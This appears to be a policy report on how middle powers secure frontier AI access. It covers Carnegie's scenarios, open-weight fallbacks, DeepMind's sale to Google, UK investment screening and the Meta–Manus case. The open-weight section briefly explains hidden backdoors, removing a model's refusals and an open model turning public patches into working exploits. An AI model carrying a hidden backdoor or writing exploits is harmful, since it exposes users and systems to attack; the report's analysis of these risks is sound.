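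The simulated networks have no human defenders, so success there doesn't prove a model could break into a well-run bank. AISI also warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. It thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did little to get the best out of them.

All of these comparisons measure the lag from the date a developer releases a closed model, so if labs hold back more of their best work, the published lag could shrink while the true lag grows.

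### Carnegie's four scenarios

Whether a country can accept a less capable model depends on how the gap between it and the best models will change, which nobody knows. Winter-Levy and co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment therefore describe four scenarios, based on whether progress at the frontier is fast or slow and whether the frontier premium, the best models' lead over the alternatives, is high or low.

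They call fast progress with a large premium "Chokepoint World". In this scenario, huge amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, the leading labs learn to stop rivals from training on their models' answers, and American export controls keep China short of chips. Washington then has the motive and the means to ration the best systems. Allied government agencies may get some access, but the public gets very little. For some countries, the best strategy is to control something that frontier AI needs, or to have other ties with the United States that mean a cutoff would hurt Washington too.

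The names of the other three scenarios suggest which conditions each describes. "Tiered Access" fits slow progress with a large premium. Restrictions would still hurt, but governments would have time to negotiate their priority for access. "Transform or Die" fits fast progress with a small premium, where everyone can get powerful models and the danger is reorganising firms and ministries too slowly. "Adopt for Advantage" fits slow progress with a small premium. In that scenario, a country would gain most by putting ordinary models to good use before its competitors do, and would have little reason to pay for a frontier model of its own.

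Governments must choose before they know which future they will face, so Winter-Levy and co-authors look for policies that work in several. They judge that leverage over the supply chain would be valuable in nearly all of these futures, especially those where AI most threatens middle powers. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the worst outcomes. They also warn against waiting for certainty, noting that Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

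The two variables are linked, as the Carnegie paper acknowledges, because progress that comes from ever more compute also favours whoever has the most compute. One country can be in two scenarios at once. The premium is probably small for a tax office that sorts letters and large for the agency that guards that office's network, so a single national answer on whether the country needs the best model will be wrong for one of them.

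### Open-weight models as a fallback

A government can download an open-weight model, run it without sending data back to the developer, and adapt it to particular work. It can also remove the model's refusals, which is useful to a cyber agency that needs to simulate attacks. But everyone else can do the same, and no one can recall the model if criminals misuse it.

Yadav points out that developers usually keep the training data and the details of later training secret, so a government can't rule out bias or a hidden backdoor just by downloading the weights. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only in response to a certain trigger. The government also can't produce the next version itself, so it must wait for someone to publish a better one.

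Open models are cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. AISI paid roughly $85 for a long simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated that the same amount of text would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But those prices are for running the models on a provider's servers, and a government that wants protection from a cutoff needs to use its own chips or a domestic company's.

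The largest open models need a lot of chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). At one byte per weight, a single copy takes up 2.8 terabytes, which is the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Those chips cost around a million dollars, and answering questions requires more memory on top of that. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would halve the number of chips needed to hold them, but might reduce quality. The model uses only part of its weights for each word, which saves computation, but all of them still have to be in memory. A ministry could afford to run one copy, but a whole health service would need many.

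Smaller models are a cheaper backup. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card take a year or less to match a frontier model's performance. A clinic that can accept a longer lag behind the frontier could run one on a good desktop computer.

The strongest open models are Chinese, which may be the fallback's greatest weakness. *Against Comparative Advantage* observes that frontier AI matters most in the fields where relying on China is riskiest for middle powers, since no one can reliably detect a backdoor. Running the model on an isolated network stops it from sending data out, but it could still write subtly flawed code. Yadav also warns that the US government may come to treat companies that build on Chinese models as it treated buyers of Huawei's network equipment.

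American developers release some open models, but they have little reason to give away anything that competes with their own products. In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. The open model scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 scored 150. An open model released in July by the Chinese company Alibaba scored 146. European developers such as Mistral also release open models.

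Chinese companies might also stop publishing their models' weights. Frontier models cost billions to develop, and a company that gives one away finds it harder to earn that back. *Against Comparative Advantage* notes that Alibaba withheld the weights of two recent Qwen models, and that Meta did the same with Muse Spark, partly because the model had crossed internal safety thresholds. But other Chinese developers have so far kept releasing strong models, and China's premier has named an open-source "ecosystem" as an aim. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that open models will probably offer the capabilities of today's leading closed models in 2027.

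A developer can also remove some of a model's abilities before publishing it. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. AISI's results suggest that the model kept much of that ability, but a country that relies on free models has no say in what the developer removes.

### Eighteen days without the best model

Suppose a hospital system and a national cyber-defence agency both lose access to their American model for 18 days, the length of the June order, and fall back on an open one.

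The hospitals use the model to draft 5,000 discharge letters a day. This saves 15 minutes a letter, or 1,250 staff hours a day, so with no replacement they would lose 22,500 hours over the 18 days. Suppose instead that they have an open model on their own chips, which saves 90% as much time once they have spent three days switching over and checking the letters for errors. They would lose 3,750 hours during the switch and 1,875 over the next 15 days. Because most of the loss comes from the switch, rehearsing it would help these hospitals more than a better open model would. If they had to order chips first, the chips would not arrive until after the 18 days were over.

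The agency uses the model to search government software for flaws. Suppose the best model would have found 50 serious flaws in the 18 days and the open model finds 35. Criminals using the same open model will mostly miss the other 15 too, so the agency loses little protection against them. A hostile state with a better model could find those 15 and break in, and it may still have access to government systems after the agency gets the American model back. How much the agency loses depends on who is attacking, which it may not know.

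A government has little time to defend itself, even against criminals. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. An agency already running an open model can at least test its own systems the same way. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a real breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

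The agency also protects the hospitals' systems. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted by The Next Web, says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A gang could change tactics twice in 18 days, so the hospitals might lose more from the agency using a weaker model than from using one themselves.

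## What does a country lose when its leading AI lab is sold abroad?

A country with its own leading lab would have less need to rent American models or download Chinese ones. Britain had the beginnings of such a lab in DeepMind, until its founders sold the company to Google in January 2014. For twelve years Britain lost less than it might have, because Google left the lab's chief executive and much of its research in London. Then, in August 2026, Google gave day-to-day control to a manager in California, and it didn't need the British government's permission to do so.

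### Why the founders sold

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis wanted to find "a meta-solution to any problem", according to Verdict's *UK's over dependence on Google's DeepMind harms its global AI competitiveness*. When Google bought the company in 2014, it had a program that taught itself to play Atari games but very little revenue. Google did not announce the price. IT Pro's *Google to acquire AI company DeepMind* repeated a report of $400 million at the time, but later accounts generally give £400 million. It was Google's largest European purchase up to then.

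DeepMind named access to compute as a reason for selling, according to the AI Now Institute, an American research group. Money was the other reason. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, explains that Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists do long-term research without worrying much about revenue. Ian Hogarth, an investor who later chaired the British government's AI taskforce, estimated in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism* that DeepMind would have needed to raise close to half a billion dollars over the following four years to carry out a similar plan alone. He thought raising that much was reasonable in the investment boom of 2018 but "a tall order" in 2014.

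The promises the founders sought from Google were about how it would use the technology. Hassabis sold on the condition that Google would not hand the technology over for military use, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary. Suleyman pushed hardest for an ethics and safety board, according to a *Book review* of Mallaby's biography. Google agreed to a board but never published the names of its members. By 2026, Google had agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons.

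None of these promises was made to the British government. When the American drugmaker Pfizer tried to buy AstraZeneca the same year, it offered Downing Street commitments to protect British interests, according to ThePrint's *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026). There is no record of a similar offer over DeepMind, and the government made no formal statement about the sale. Parliament's official record for 2014 mentions the company once, in a House of Lords debate several months after the sale.

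No competition regulator examined the deal either. *Should we break up Google DeepMind*, which argues that regulators should still review it, attributes this to rules that measure a company by its sales. Britain's main test at the time was whether the target's domestic turnover exceeded £70 million, and DeepMind's was far below that. The other test was whether the merged companies would supply at least a quarter of some market, which is hard to apply to a lab that sells almost nothing. Britain did not yet have the investment-screening law it uses today.

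### From semi-independence to August 2026

Google was a generous owner. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and that year Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. By then DeepMind had built AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go. Hassabis won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, the lab's program for predicting protein structures.

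DeepMind's founders still wanted to leave Google. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded the American investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making the lab independent again, and their lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. Google refused. If the founders could not negotiate independence with $1 billion pledged, a British minister with no legal power to compel Google would hardly have done better.

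In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian lab, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. A Bloomberg column in ThePrint says DeepMind was externally a US takeover but became a British one inside the company.

That ended on 5 August 2026, when Hassabis gave up the chief executive role to become chairman of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had joined DeepMind before the sale, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models. He is a senior vice president and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu and Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important project on AI for coding, had both moved to Google's Californian headquarters earlier in the year.

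Google had business reasons for this. Researchers had kept working on two continents after the merger, which complicated decisions and frustrated staff on both, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Google's next flagship model was months late, and rivals were hiring its best people. Hassabis remains in London, where Google has a new office, and the company calls the city an important hub. But most of the people who run Gemini are now in California.

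### What stayed in Britain

Britain's clearest gain from the sale was in research. The AI Now Institute cites a 2023 calculation that Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers was 7.2% with DeepMind and 1.9% without it. A lab owned by Google therefore accounted for nearly three-quarters of Britain's share. This can be read as a benefit of the sale, since Google paid for the work, or as a sign that Britain had little other highly cited AI research.

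Britain also collected tax on the researchers' pay. DeepMind's staff costs were about £467 million in 2019. If the Treasury took 40% of that in income tax and national insurance, it received nearly £190 million, almost half of what Google had paid for the company. The real figure was probably lower because some staff worked abroad. DeepMind would have paid almost no corporation tax that year because of its loss.

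Some of the people DeepMind trained have started companies in Britain. David Silver, one of its best-known researchers, left in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion. In *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, the technology secretary called this the largest first funding round in European history. DeepMind's chief experience officer, Simon Bouton, was planning to join CuspAI, a London start-up. Kendall also praised Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to develop drugs, but Alphabet owns that company too.

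Other DeepMind researchers have joined American competitors, including John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold and went to Anthropic. DeepMind is also only partly responsible for the success of London's technology sector. AI investment there almost doubled to $7 billion in 2025, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding in the city. Some of that money might have come without DeepMind, given London's universities and investors.

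### What went to Google

The increase in DeepMind's value since 2014 belongs to Alphabet's shareholders. Alphabet was worth about $400 billion when it bought the lab and has added roughly $4 trillion since. It is hard to know how much of that gain is due to DeepMind. ThePrint suggests assuming that the lab accounts for just 1% of Alphabet's present value, which would be about $44 billion, or some 80 times the purchase price. That would put DeepMind in the top quarter of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London stock exchange. Some of the £400 million purchase price also left Britain, because DeepMind's first investors were from Silicon Valley and Hong Kong.

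Google also decides what the lab works on, where its managers live and who may use its models. The British government can make requests, and in December 2025 it agreed a partnership with Google DeepMind on science and clean energy (Kahn, 2025, *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*). Eight months later, Hassabis was no longer running the lab, and an agreement about research projects gave the government no say in the change.

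For access, the most important loss is control over the models. Alphabet owns DeepMind's intellectual property. If the American government gave Google an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, Google would have to stop offering the model concerned to British hospitals and ministries. It would also need a licence before letting most of its London researchers work with the model, even if they had helped to build it. British ministers could not override the order, because Google's managers in California must follow American law.

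Hassabis's presence in London may have given Britain some informal protection before August 2026, since a minister could meet him easily and he might have argued for British users inside Google. He may still argue for them as chairman, but he no longer runs the teams that build and release Gemini.

### Could DeepMind have paid for frontier training?

How much Britain lost through the sale depends on what would have happened without it. For the first few years, independence looks affordable. Hogarth's estimate of the cost, half a billion dollars, was less than the £600 million that the British government set aside in 2018 for its whole AI plan. The debt Alphabet wrote off in 2019 suggests that the true cost was larger, perhaps more than twice as large, but a patient investor or a determined government could still have paid it.

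Costs then rose far higher. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. Google planned up to $205 billion of capital investment that year to support its AI work, and the $1 billion that Hoffman pledged would have covered less than two days of that spending. Those figures include the cost of serving a huge number of users, and a smaller lab could train models for less. But it could not have stayed near the frontier on the sums that British investors or ministers were used to.

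OpenAI and Anthropic show that a lab can reach the frontier without being part of a large technology company. DeepMind had a head start on both and arguably better researchers, so it might well have attracted the same investors if it had stayed independent. Ineffable's $1.1 billion in funding suggests that they will now back a London lab with no product. However, DeepMind would probably have had to rely on American cloud companies for compute, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and give up shares or some of its freedom in return. It might also have needed to sell products earlier, whereas AlphaFold earned nothing while DeepMind was developing it. ThePrint doubts that DeepMind's research culture would have lasted so long without Google.

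The most likely alternative to the sale was a company run from London with mostly American money and American computers. That would still have been worth something to Britain, because managers in London would have decided who could use the models, and an American export order would not automatically have applied to everything the company made. But the US government could have put pressure on the company through its chips and cloud contracts.

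Without the sale, DeepMind might have run out of money in 2016, and Google might then have hired its researchers one by one, leaving Britain with fewer jobs and no lab.

### Hogarth, Clegg and Kyle on the sale

Four years after Google bought DeepMind, Hogarth asked whether the British government should have blocked the sale or should now buy the company back as some kind of independent entity. He found it "hard to believe" that Britain was not worse off, though he admitted that Google had been an excellent parent company and that the founders had probably chosen the most ambitious path open to them. In the long run, he favoured a non-profit, international organisation that treated AI as a global public good. He did not expect this to happen soon, and he thought that smaller countries would have more say over AI in the meantime if they protected their own companies.

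Hogarth got little support from politicians. Conservative MPs responded by citing British Leyland, the carmaker the state rescued in the 1970s at great expense and without lasting success. Labour's leaders wanted to nationalise railways and water companies, and he thought they had little interest in DeepMind.

A buyback was already difficult in 2018. Hogarth wondered whether Google would want $5 billion, $10 billion or $50 billion, and even the lowest figure was about six times the government's AI plan. It is much harder now because the 2023 merger left no separate DeepMind to buy. Gemini's developers work in Britain and the United States on Google's computers. A forced sale of the London office would give Britain a building and employment contracts, but the researchers could resign.

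Blocking DeepMind's sale in 2014 would have been easier, but it would not have paid for the company's compute. It might also have driven away other founders. Many start-ups hope to grow quickly and sell, and experts quoted in IT Pro's *Should we stop selling the crown jewels of tech?* warn that their founders might set up elsewhere if the state could block a sale. The AI Now Institute objects that DeepMind relied on American venture capital from early on and may never have been truly independent. This is a fair objection to calling DeepMind a purely British lab, but foreign shareholders would not have stopped it from making its own decisions in London.

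Nick Clegg, who was deputy prime minister when DeepMind was sold, does not regret the sale. He told the New Statesman in April 2026 that he respected the founders' decision and that the United States had offered them the quickest route to computing power and capital (Dunn, *Nick Clegg is not sorry about the AI revolution*, 2026). He called it "fantastic" that DeepMind still had its headquarters in Britain, because this kept its "intellectual capital" in London. Clegg had been Facebook's chief lobbyist for much of the time since the sale, though in the same interview he complained that Britain and Europe depend too heavily on American technology. His point about capital holds up well. His point about the headquarters always depended on where Google chose to put its managers, and it looked weaker within four months.

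Peter Kyle, the business secretary, was more regretful in June 2026 about Britain's record of losing its best technology companies. *Peter Kyle vows state will take bigger stakes* (Koopman, 2026) describes ministers as frustrated that so many firms grow up in Britain and then expand elsewhere. Kyle promised that the state would take more risks with public money and larger stakes in fast-growing companies. That kind of investment is closer to what DeepMind lacked in 2014 than a power to block the sale is.

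### Element AI, Arm and Graphcore

Three other sales show how much the outcome depends on what the buyer wants.

| Company | Buyer, year and price | What stayed | What left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Element AI, Montreal | ServiceNow (US), 2020, about $230 million | A research group in Montreal | The independent company and most of its business |
| Arm, Cambridge | SoftBank (Japan), 2016, £24 billion | The headquarters and much of the chip design | Ownership, and later the stock market listing |
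| Graphcore, Bristol | SoftBank, 2024, reportedly about $600 million | The headquarters and chip design | Ownership |

Element AI is the worst case of the three. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, co-founded it in 2016, and investors including Quebec's public pension fund put in more than $250 million. It struggled to turn its research into products that sold. ServiceNow, the Californian software company that bought it, mainly wanted the researchers, so it wound down most of the customer contracts and laid off many other employees. Canada kept some good jobs, and Bengio stayed at his university in Montreal. But Element AI's business was too weak to survive alone, so public investment did not keep the company Canadian.

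Arm designs the processors in nearly all smartphones, and it was highly profitable when SoftBank bought it. The British government allowed the sale despite calls to stop it. SoftBank promised to keep the headquarters in Cambridge and double the number of British staff within five years. ThePrint warns that such pledges usually expire or leave room for evasion. SoftBank's pledges expired in September 2021, and six months later Arm announced plans to cut up to 15% of its staff worldwide, mostly in Britain and the United States. Arm listed its shares in New York in 2023 and is now worth about $370 billion, according to Koopman, more than eleven times what SoftBank paid.

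In 2018 Hogarth listed the AI chip designer Graphcore among the promising British companies that were still independent, and asked what the government would do when a foreign giant made them a multi-billion-dollar offer. Investors valued Graphcore at $2.8 billion in 2020, but it could not win enough customers from Nvidia. SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for less than investors had put in. The engineers stayed in Britain, and SoftBank had the money to keep paying them.

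## When can a government stop an AI company or its technology from passing to a foreign owner?

Seven years after Google bought DeepMind, Britain passed a law that lets ministers examine such a purchase, attach conditions to it or block it. Canada and the EU's member states have similar laws. In April 2026 China used its own version to make Meta give up Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore before Meta bought it.

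### How Britain screens a purchase

Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, which took effect in January 2022, a buyer needs the government's approval before completing a purchase if the target works in one of 17 sensitive sectors and the buyer's holding would rise above 25%, above 50%, or to 75% or more. An investor who goes from 30% to 45% crosses none of these thresholds. The target's sales don't matter, unlike in the competition tests that DeepMind's takeover did not meet in 2014.

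AI is one of the 17 sectors, but many AI companies fall outside it. *Schedule 3 Artificial intelligence*, which defines the sector in the regulations, covers companies that research AI or make products with it for any of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. The government first proposed a broader definition, but narrowed it to these higher-risk uses to spare other businesses the paperwork and help the British AI industry grow, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *UK Government publishes revised sector definitions for mandatory notification*.

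Once a buyer has notified the government, officials check that the form is complete, which took 11 working days on average in the year to March 2026. They then have 30 working days to clear the deal or "call it in" for a closer look. A call-in starts an assessment of 30 working days, which ministers can extend by 45, and for longer if the buyer agrees, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026). Days when officials are waiting for information don't count. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) puts the median time from notification to decision at 122 working days, or nearly six months, for deals that ended in restrictions.

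At the end of the review, ministers can clear the deal, impose conditions or block it. Conditions have included security checks on staff and buildings, rules on data protection, and a duty to tell the government before taking certain actions. Ministers can also order the buyer to undo a completed purchase. The buyer has 28 days to challenge a decision in court.

Ministers can also call in a deal they weren't notified of for up to five years after it closes, if they act within six months of learning about it. The five-year limit doesn't apply if the buyer was required to notify them and didn't. In that case the purchase is legally void, and the buyer risks a fine of £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher, though the government has not yet fined anyone.

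### How often ministers intervene in AI deals

The UK government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026 and cleared 95.6% of those it reviewed without further action, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It called in 60 deals and issued nine final orders, the formal decisions that restrict a deal. Eight set conditions, and the ninth blocked a deal concerning a joint venture between Versarien, a British advanced-materials company, and a Chinese firm.

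AI featured in 7% of the call-ins (about four deals), down from 21% (about 12) the year before. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026) lists the sectors involved in the nine final orders, and AI is not among them. So in a year of heavy investment in British AI, ministers restricted no purchases on the grounds of the target's AI work. The numbers are too small to show whether officials have lost interest in AI or saw fewer worrying deals. Data infrastructure rose from 11% of call-ins to 30% over the same period.

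In its consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the UK government promised to redefine the AI sector to exclude companies that only use AI and concentrate on those that create or modify it. Law firms describe this as a narrowing, which it is for most businesses, but the proposals also add work that creates or improves AI capabilities. They may therefore cover a developer of general-purpose models more clearly than the present list of uses does. In late September 2026 the change still needed secondary legislation.

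### DeepMind's sale under today's rules

Ministers can't use the Act against the 2014 sale, because their power over past deals goes back only to 12 November 2020. Suppose instead that Google made the same purchase today, buying a London lab with almost no revenue and a program that had taught itself to play Atari games.

Google would be buying every share, so it would cross all the ownership thresholds. Whether it had to notify the government would depend on the purpose of the lab's research. A program that plays Atari from the screen has to recognise objects, but it would be hard to argue that object recognition is the aim of a company seeking general intelligence. Google would probably notify anyway. If it didn't, ministers could call in the deal for review at any time over the next five years.

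Officials would then weigh the risk factors that Michelmores' *National Security Investment Act 2021* describes: the target, the buyer, and how much control the buyer gains. Google would gain full control. The target would raise concern if officials thought its general learning program could be used in weapons or cyberattacks. Google would be a reassuring buyer because it is from an allied country and has a large British business, although American buyers are not exempt, and two of the nine final orders in 2025–26 involved them. Even so, officials would find it hard to justify blocking the deal on this evidence, and would most likely clear it or set conditions.

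A condition on DeepMind's sale to Google could have been worthwhile. In 2025 ministers let a buyer take over Oxford Nanoscience only if it kept manufacturing in Britain and supplying from there, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. Ministers might similarly have required Google to keep certain DeepMind research in London and let the British government continue using it. A duty to consult ministers before moving control of the lab would have mattered in August 2026, when Google put a manager in California in charge.

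If British officials had set conditions on Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, they could hardly have foreseen Gemini, and a promise to the British government would not exempt Google from a US export order.

### Security grounds and economic grounds

The British Act lets ministers restrict a deal only to protect national security. Most of what Britain lost when DeepMind was sold was economic, such as the rise in the company's value and the power to decide where its managers work. Ministers could not lawfully block a sale to keep these. Dependence on a foreign supplier is harder to classify, because losing access to a lab's models is a security problem for an intelligence agency that relies on them but probably a commercial one for a retailer.

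The Act doesn't define national security, which leaves ministers some discretion over what it covers. RUSI finds that "loss of assured UK access" to important capabilities is a recurring concern in their decisions. In July 2026 the new government announced that it would move the screening unit from the Cabinet Office to the business department, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). The department that seeks foreign investment will then also screen it, and it is too early to tell which role will influence the other.

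Canada has an economic test separate from its security reviews. Under the Investment Canada Act, a foreign buyer taking control of a large company must show that the purchase is of "net benefit" to Canada, considering factors such as jobs, research and Canadian participation in management. For a private American buyer, the test applies only if the company is worth roughly C$2 billion or more. Element AI sold for far less, so the test did not apply, although the sale was a major loss for Canada's AI industry. Security reviews have no minimum value and can cover minority stakes. Since March 2025, the government's guidelines for these reviews have also mentioned economic security, which makes them more similar to the economic test.

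The EU's revised rules on screening foreign investment leave the decision to each country, so if an American company bid for Mistral, the French government would decide and the EU could not veto its choice. The rules take full effect on 17 January 2028, according to Paul Weiss' *The new EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026). Every member state must then require prior approval for foreign purchases of companies that research or develop certain AI technologies, and may screen more widely. Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*, written before the final text appeared, describes the AI category as general-purpose AI relevant to space or defence. The rules also cover a foreign buyer that acts through a subsidiary inside the EU, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026).

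| | Britain | Canada | EU rules from 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounds for stopping a purchase | National security | National security; for very large companies, lack of net benefit | Security or public order |
| Who decides | A minister | The federal government | Each member state |
| Time limit for reviewing unnotified deals | Five years, or none if the buyer had a duty to notify | Up to five years | At least 15 months, at national discretion |

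A government that wants to protect an economic interest can also hold a golden share in a company. The company's constitution gives this single share a veto over certain decisions. The British government has one in the engine maker Rolls-Royce. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the American government obtained one that lets the president stop the company from moving its headquarters or sending production abroad.

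A special share in DeepMind could have let Britain veto the company's sale or the relocation of its management. The government would have needed to get the share early, most naturally in return for public investment. But other investors might have offered less for a company they could not freely sell. EU countries have less freedom to use such shares, because the EU's highest court has struck down several as barriers to the movement of capital.

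### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing the web and writing reports. Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in China in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched it in March 2025 using other developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude. That summer, after raising $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, the start-up rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal after Beijing block* (2026).

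Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Within weeks, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and outbound investment. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, prohibited the purchase under the country's security review of foreign investment and ordered the parties to undo it, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law".

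Separating Manus from Meta took months. By 12 June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On 11 August Manus told its users that it would become independent again. It scheduled the deletion of some users' data from the period of Meta's ownership for 23 and 24 August. Those users had to back up their own data and go without their accounts for about two days. By early September Manus was operating under its original founders, according to *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (TechNode, 2026).

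Manus was fairly easy to separate from Meta because it still had its own product and founders, and Meta had owned it for only four months when the order came. Even so, Meta's engineers kept the knowledge they had gained from its code.

### Why Beijing could reach a Singapore company

Manus was legally a Singaporean company when an American company bought it, but its engineers had developed the original technology in China, so Chinese officials could argue that moving it to Singapore was itself an export. Manus's earlier investors included Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. Founders with relatives, property or colleagues in China also have strong reasons to obey the Chinese government, which can restrict its citizens' travel.

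Beijing also had leverage over Meta, the buyer. Meta's services are blocked in China, but Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion on its advertising in 2024 to reach customers elsewhere. Fighting the order could have put much more than $2 billion at risk. Singapore also had legal authority over Manus, but that did not protect the sale.

A smaller state has some of this leverage. British screening law can apply to companies based abroad, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Britain's competition regulator has also forced Meta to sell Giphy, an American library of animated images. Meta bought Giphy in 2020 for a reported $400 million and sold it in 2023 for $53 million. Neither company was British, but Meta had too many British users and advertisers to ignore the regulator.

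Giphy was a minor purchase, however, and a buyer would fight harder to keep a frontier lab. The US government might back the buyer and threaten tariffs, which would hurt Denmark or Singapore far more than they would hurt China. A democratic government also can't pressure founders' families. Its best chance is to act before the sale closes, while the staff and the technology are still in the country.

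### Controls on exporting a country's own technology

Besides screening who buys a company, a state can put the company's technology under export control. This can stop a sale in practice, because few buyers want a company without its technology. In 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added content-recommendation technology to its export control list and so gained a say over whether TikTok's algorithm could be transferred.

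On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of it through a website, app or programming interface. In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department cut off hosted access to Anthropic's models. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

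For countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models, the exemptions matter most. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, so the rules wouldn't affect models that have already been downloaded. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing, which may be a formality but would give Beijing a chance to block a release. The draft could also let Beijing intervene earlier in a case like Manus, since a company would need permission before moving a listed agent technology to Singapore.

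A middle power could copy these export controls, but they would work badly for a lab with a foreign parent. If Britain required a licence each time Google DeepMind sent new model weights to California, researchers in the two offices could not work on the same model from day to day. A general licence would solve that problem but remove most of the protection. Google might also respond by starting its next project in California. Export controls work better for a product that foreigners need and can't make themselves, such as Dutch chipmaking machines.

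### Deals that screening can miss

Licence-and-hire deals are the most obvious gap in governments' powers to block foreign takeovers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI start-up, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's technology, and bought no controlling stake. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI five months later. If a foreign company did this to a British lab, it would get the lab's researchers and the right to use its models without any change in the lab's shareholders.

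British ministers can review the purchase of an asset, including a licence to use technology, as well as the purchase of a company. The first deal they blocked under the Act, in 2022, was a licence for vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester to a Chinese company. But buyers have no general duty to notify asset deals, so officials have to find out about them. Ministers also cannot forbid researchers to accept a job, and the researchers may be most of what the buyer wants. Competition law has gone a little further. In September 2024 Britain's regulator decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, because the team and the licence together amounted to a business, but it then cleared the deal.

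A foreign cloud company could gain great influence over a lab without crossing the 25% threshold, by buying a 20% stake and becoming its only supplier of chips. Ministers could still call in the deal if the stake let the investor materially influence the lab's policy. They would find it harder to act on influence that came only from the supply contract.

Governments may find it hardest to screen sales of companies that move abroad early. The British duty to notify applies only if the target carries on the sensitive activity in the United Kingdom. A founder who expects to sell to an American company can register the business in Delaware and hire the first engineers in San Francisco at the start, when there is little to screen. An established British company can put a new American holding company above itself. The government plans to exempt some internal reorganisations from notification but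 has not yet published the details. If the exemption covered moves like this, established companies could come under an American parent without notifying the government.

### Does screening drive investors away?

There is little sign in the British figures of a general retreat by investors, although founders and investors often object that screening makes start-ups harder to sell and therefore harder to fund. Notifications rose by 16% in one year and 46% over two years, and only 0.4% of notified deals ended in restrictions. AI investment in London almost doubled in 2025, while the screening law was fully in force.

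Those figures are inconclusive because they leave out deals that nobody proposed. Goodwin suggests that interventions may be rare partly because buyers now avoid risky purchases. Chinese investors' share of call-ins fell from 41% to 30% in two years, which Baker McKenzie thinks may be because they are less keen to invest in Britain. Some of that decline may be deterrence that ministers want. An increase in notifications may reflect greater awareness of the law or more defence deals as much as confidence in British AI.

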